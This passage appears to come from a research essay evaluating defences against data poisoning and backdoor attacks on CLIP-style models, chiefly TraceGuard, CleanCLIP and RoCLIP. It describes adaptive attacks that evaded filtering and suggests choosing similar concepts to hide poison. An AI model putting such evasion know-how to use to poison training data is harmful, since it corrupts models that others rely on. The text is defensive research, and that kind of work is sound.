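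A higher learning rate doesn't necessarily remove more of the false association. After five epochs, Hit@10 for sheep-to-aeroplane was 0.048 at a rate of $10^{-5}$ and 0.008 at $10^{-4}$, but 0.472 at $10^{-3}$.

Clean fine-tuning can separate two concepts only if the clean data show how they differ. Visual Genome has many captions about sheep, and even a vague one can move sheep away from aeroplanes in embedding space. But a clean caption such as "a box of tablets" would move medicine A back towards medicine packets in general, including medicine B. Batches that contain both medicines would be most useful for separating them, but if each medicine appears in one in 10,000 pairs, only about one in 6,000 batches of 128 pairs would contain both. I therefore expect similar, rare concepts to need clean examples chosen to separate them.

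Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, also fine-tune on clean data, but they add a second loss to CLIP's usual one. It compares each image only with altered copies of images, and each text only with altered copies of texts. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}=a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}+b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copies}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}$ is CLIP's usual loss and the weights $a$ and $b$ are both 1 by default. The second loss brings an image closer to its own altered copy and pushes it away from the copies of other images. The idea is that the model learns what an image shows independently of its caption, which weakens the link between a trigger and the attacker's chosen text.

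Bansal and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of 3 million image-text pairs so that a trigger would make CLIP classify any image as a banana, then repaired the model with 100,000 clean pairs. In the poisoned model, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image with and without a faint blended trigger was 0.19. The repair raised it to about 0.7, compared with 0.8 in a model that had never been poisoned.

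A concept swap has no trigger that the extra loss could teach the model to ignore. An altered copy of a photo of medicine A still shows A, so bringing the photo and its copy together does not correct a false link to B's captions. The loss also pushes A's photos away from B's when both are in a batch, which could help a little, but most of the correction would have to come from the ordinary CLIP loss on clean pairs.

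### Older defences against newer attacks

Several of these defences did much worse in later tests. Li and colleagues compared each defended model with a matching undefended one. In the table, the first number is the fall in attack success and the second is the change in performance on clean inputs, both in percentage points. A negative first number means the attack succeeded more often with the defence.

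| Defence | AtoB (2022) | BadCLIP (2024) | *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) | BadCLIP++ (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | 20.8 / −59.0 | 0.0 / +25.5 | 92.9 / −17.8 | 85.4 / −5.2 |
| *CleanCLIP* | 15.2 / −8.9 | 10.3 / −12.1 | 0.2 / +11.4 | 4.0 / −1.4 |
| SafeCLIP | 19.8 / −74.5 | 0.1 / −2.6 | 4.6 / −55.4 | 64.4 / −25.2 |
| Semantic Shield | −24.6 / +0.3 | 19.0 / −23.5 | −1.4 / −6.8 | 27.0 / −23.6 |

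RoCLIP is the most effective defence against the two newest attacks, but it stops AtoB only by ruining the model. Its result against BadCLIP is hard to interpret because the defended model was 25 points better on clean inputs than the undefended one, which may have trained badly. CleanCLIP has little effect on three of the four attacks, but it reduced the success rate of C² ATTACK, whose trigger is a concept, by 91.8 points. Much of that reduction probably came from clean, correctly labelled photos of the trigger concept.

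None of these tests varies how similar the concepts are. They do show that a defence can fail for reasons unrelated to similarity, so a test on similar concepts also needs a distant pair for comparison.

### Looking for relations across the dataset

TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues released in September 2026, examines how training examples relate to one another. It starts from the fact that a few poison pairs must together have a large effect on the model. Let $J$ measure how strongly the model shows the attacker's behaviour, and suppose the attack needs to raise $J$ by at least $\kappa$. Li and colleagues approximate the increase as

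$$\Delta J=R+\epsilon\sum_z I(z)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poison rate, $I(z)$ is the combined influence of the poison pairs that share a pattern $z$, and $R$ covers everything the approximation leaves out. The pattern might be a trigger or the false link from A to B. If all the poison pairs share one pattern, a successful attack requires

$$I(z)\ge\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon}$$

An attacker who cuts the poison rate to a tenth therefore needs ten times as much influence, if $\kappa$ and $R$ stay the same. The result is useful only if $|R|$ is smaller than $\kappa$, which Li and colleagues assume.

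The poison pairs' influence depends on how well their gradients align. In a linear layer, the cosine between two examples' gradients is the cosine between their inputs to the layer multiplied by the cosine between their error signals. If those two cosines are 0.6 and 0.9, the gradients have a cosine of 0.54. Li and colleagues therefore search the dataset for pairs that the model represents similarly and that push it towards the same mistake.

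The trace may not be equally visible for every pair of concepts. If the model already distinguishes poorly between A and B, a smaller increase in $J$ might be enough to confuse them, which would reduce $\kappa$ and the influence that the attack needs. How often this happens is uncertain because similarity has competing effects on training.

TraceGuard can't measure influence directly, because it filters the data before training. It uses fixed CLIP encoders and six measurements instead. Two of them are called Neighbor Support:

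$$S_{I\to T}(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_I(i)}\cos\big(G(c_i),G(c_j)\big)$$

$$S_{T\to I}(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_T(i)}\cos\big(F(x_i),F(x_j)\big)$$

Here, $\mathcal N_I(i)$ contains the $k=10$ examples whose images are closest to image $x_i$, and $\mathcal N_T(i)$ contains the 10 whose texts are closest to text $c_i$. The first formula measures whether examples with similar images also have similar texts, and the second measures the same thing starting from similar texts. Low support suggests that example $i$ may be poisoned.

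If an aeroplane photo has a caption about sheep, its nearest images show other aeroplanes. Their captions might have an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with the sheep caption, compared with 0.80 for a correct aeroplane caption. If the photo shows a cow instead, its neighbours' captions describe animals in fields, and the average might be 0.75, so Neighbor Support would hardly distinguish the false caption from a correct one.

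The *MP-Nav* test is consistent with this concern. The typical poison pair had more image-to-text support than the typical clean pair, so it looked less suspicious by this measure. But this support may have come from other poison pairs, rather than from the similarity of the concepts. This would have happened if the poison pairs were one another's nearest neighbours and had similar texts. Li and colleagues found that the poison images were close together, which they attribute to *MP-Nav*'s selection of examples.

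The other measurements include Neighbor Disagreement, which follows image and text neighbours in both orders, and how much a pair's similarity to its neighbours differs between the two modalities. TraceGuard also measures how often a short phrase recurs and whether deleting it makes a text fit its image's neighbours better.

### Combining the rankings

TraceGuard converts each measurement to a percentile and uses the percentiles to build five rankings. One ranking takes the geometric mean of the two Neighbor Support percentiles, so a pair must be suspicious in both directions to rank highly. For example, percentiles of 0.90 and 0.40 give only 0.60. Three other rankings take the largest of several percentiles, so a high percentile isn't lowered by a low one. The fifth uses Neighbor Disagreement alone.

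For each example, TraceGuard counts how many of the five rankings place it in their top 10%. It then chooses the ranking whose top examples have the highest counts and decides how much of it to treat as suspicious. For a share $p$ of the data, let $c$ be the average count inside the suspicious set minus the average outside it. Among the shares for which $c$ is at least 1, TraceGuard chooses the one with the highest $p(c-2)$:

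| Share of the data | Average count inside | Average count outside | $c$ | $p(c-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.08 | 2.13 | 0.025 |

In this made-up example, the defence would start with 10% of the data. It would then look for a better set, either by finding uncommon phrases that the suspicious examples share or by looking for a sharp drop in a measurement after the first few examples. If one of these sets had a larger $c$, that set would replace the original.

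This last step was essential against *MP-Nav*. The first set contained only 5% of the poison pairs and 20.1% of the clean ones, while the final set contained all the poison pairs and far fewer clean ones. When Li and colleagues switched off the search for a sharp drop, the attack succeeded 96.3% of the time, about as often as with no defence.

### How well TraceGuard works

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. After training on what remained, the measure of attack success was at most 1% in 13 configurations. The results for Shadowcast and several related attacks were:

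| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Fall in attack success, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtoB | 99.5% | 4.7% | 19.8 |
| Shadowcast | 100% | 7.4% | 97.0 |
| C² ATTACK | 99.6% | 4.0% | 92.9 |
| Concept-guided backdoor | 100% | 0.0% | 68.5 |
| *ToxicTextCLIP* | 91.3% | 4.1% | −0.9 |

*ToxicTextCLIP* shows that the share of poison removed can be a misleading measure of a defence. TraceGuard detected more than 90% of the poison, yet the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate control run, removing only the detected poison left a few poison pairs, which were enough for a 79% success rate. Removing all the poison reduced the rate to 1.6%.

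An attacker who knows about TraceGuard can sometimes evade it. Li and colleagues reworded *MP-Nav*'s poison texts in up to eight ways, but the filter still caught every pair. Altering the images to hide their unusual neighbours lowered detection to 75%, but the attack then succeeded only 3.9% of the time even without a defence. Adaptation worked better for a backdoor that uses an ordinary word as its trigger. With two alternative wordings, TraceGuard caught only 12.7% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded in 16.5% of tests after filtering, compared with 1.6% for the original version.

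These adaptive attacks kept the same concepts. An attacker could instead choose a pair of concepts whose images and texts have nearly the same neighbours. This might hide the poison without changing the pictures or weakening the attack, but no one appears to have tried it.

The choice of encoder may be a more immediate problem. Li and colleagues repeated the filtering with four other pairs of image and text encoders:

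| Encoders | *MP-Nav* poison removed | Clean data removed | Shadowcast poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 4.5% | 100% | 7.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0% | 11.3% | 3% | 11.3% |
| CLIP RN50 | 0% | 5.0% | 2% | 5.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 49.9% |
| SigLIP | 0% | 9.7% | 100% | 7.4% |

Only the default encoders detected *MP-Nav* without discarding over half of the clean data. Encoders may differ more on the neighbours of similar concepts, but this can't be the whole explanation, because detection of AtoB also fell, from 99.5% to between 1.4% and 8.4%, with all four alternative encoders. The strong headline results therefore depend partly on a lucky choice of encoder.

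TraceGuard also removes data when there is no attack. It discarded 5% to 10% of three clean datasets and 20% of a mixture of several sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41.4% of the examples from Conceptual Captions but only 5.7% of those from COCO's validation set. A defender can't treat a removed pair as evidence of poisoning, and a dataset from many sources could lose much of its variety.

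### What the MP-Nav tests leave open

Li and colleagues tested five defences against *MP-Nav*, all during the fine-tuning of a generative model:

| Defence | Poison removed | Fall in attack success, points | Change in clean accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text similarity filter | 0% | 12.7 | −0.7 |
| VDC | 0% | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Detect-CLIP-Backdoor-Samples | 10% | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Robust Instruction Tuning | Not a filter | 94.3 | −36.8 |
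| TraceGuard | 100% | 93.7 | −14.2 |

Detect-CLIP-Backdoor-Samples looks for examples with an unusual density of neighbours, and Robust Instruction Tuning constrains training. The similarity filter reduced attack success by 12.7 points without removing any poison, so the drop does not show that it detected the poison. In another run, removing randomly chosen clean pairs reduced attack success by 18 points.

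Clean accuracy was 88.3% for the poisoned model but fell to 70.2% when Li and colleagues removed all the poison and kept every clean pair. Losing clean data therefore does not fully explain the fall in clean accuracy with TraceGuard either. Shadowcast's poison pairs look like correct examples of the destination concept, so they may have taught the model something useful for the test. In the same control, the model gave the attacker's answer only 0.17% of the time, which serves as a clean baseline for the attack.

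The *MP-Nav* results probably come from only about 20 poison pairs, since the reported detection rates are all multiples of 5%. More importantly, Li and colleagues did not vary how similar the concepts were.

Researchers could fill much of this gap without training any models. For each of PASCAL's 380 source-destination pairs, they could make the same number of AtoB poison pairs from randomly chosen captions and photos, then measure how many a filter catches when it is allowed to delete 5% of the clean data. Plotting the number caught against the similarity of the concept centres, and against the four similarities that make up that score, would show where detection starts to fail. They should repeat the detection measurement with several encoders and measure concept similarity with a different one, so that one encoder's errors don't affect both measurements.

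RoCLIP and clean fine-tuning need training runs, so a smaller sample of concept pairs would be more practical. To test one defence on 30 pairs spread evenly from similar to distant, researchers could train three defended and three undefended poisoned models per pair, or 180 in total, plus a few clean models. Every pair would need the same number of clean source examples.

They should then calculate how much of the attack's effect survives the defence:

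$$\frac{\text{defended}-\text{clean}}{\text{undefended}-\text{clean}}$$

In the earlier made-up example, poisoning raised Hit@10 from 0.70 to 0.95 for the similar pair and from 0.03 to 0.90 for the distant one. If a defence lowers the similar pair's score to 0.80, only 40% of the poisoning's effect remains, even though a score of 0.80 alone would suggest that the defence failed. If it lowers the distant pair's score to 0.12, about 10% remains. This calculation should exclude pairs on which the undefended attack barely works, because dividing by a very small effect makes the result meaningless.

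The researchers should also count how many clean examples each defence deletes, with separate counts for the source and destination concepts. A defence that deletes only 5% of the clean examples across the dataset could still remove most of the correct examples of a rare medicine, leaving the model less able to recognise it than before the defence.
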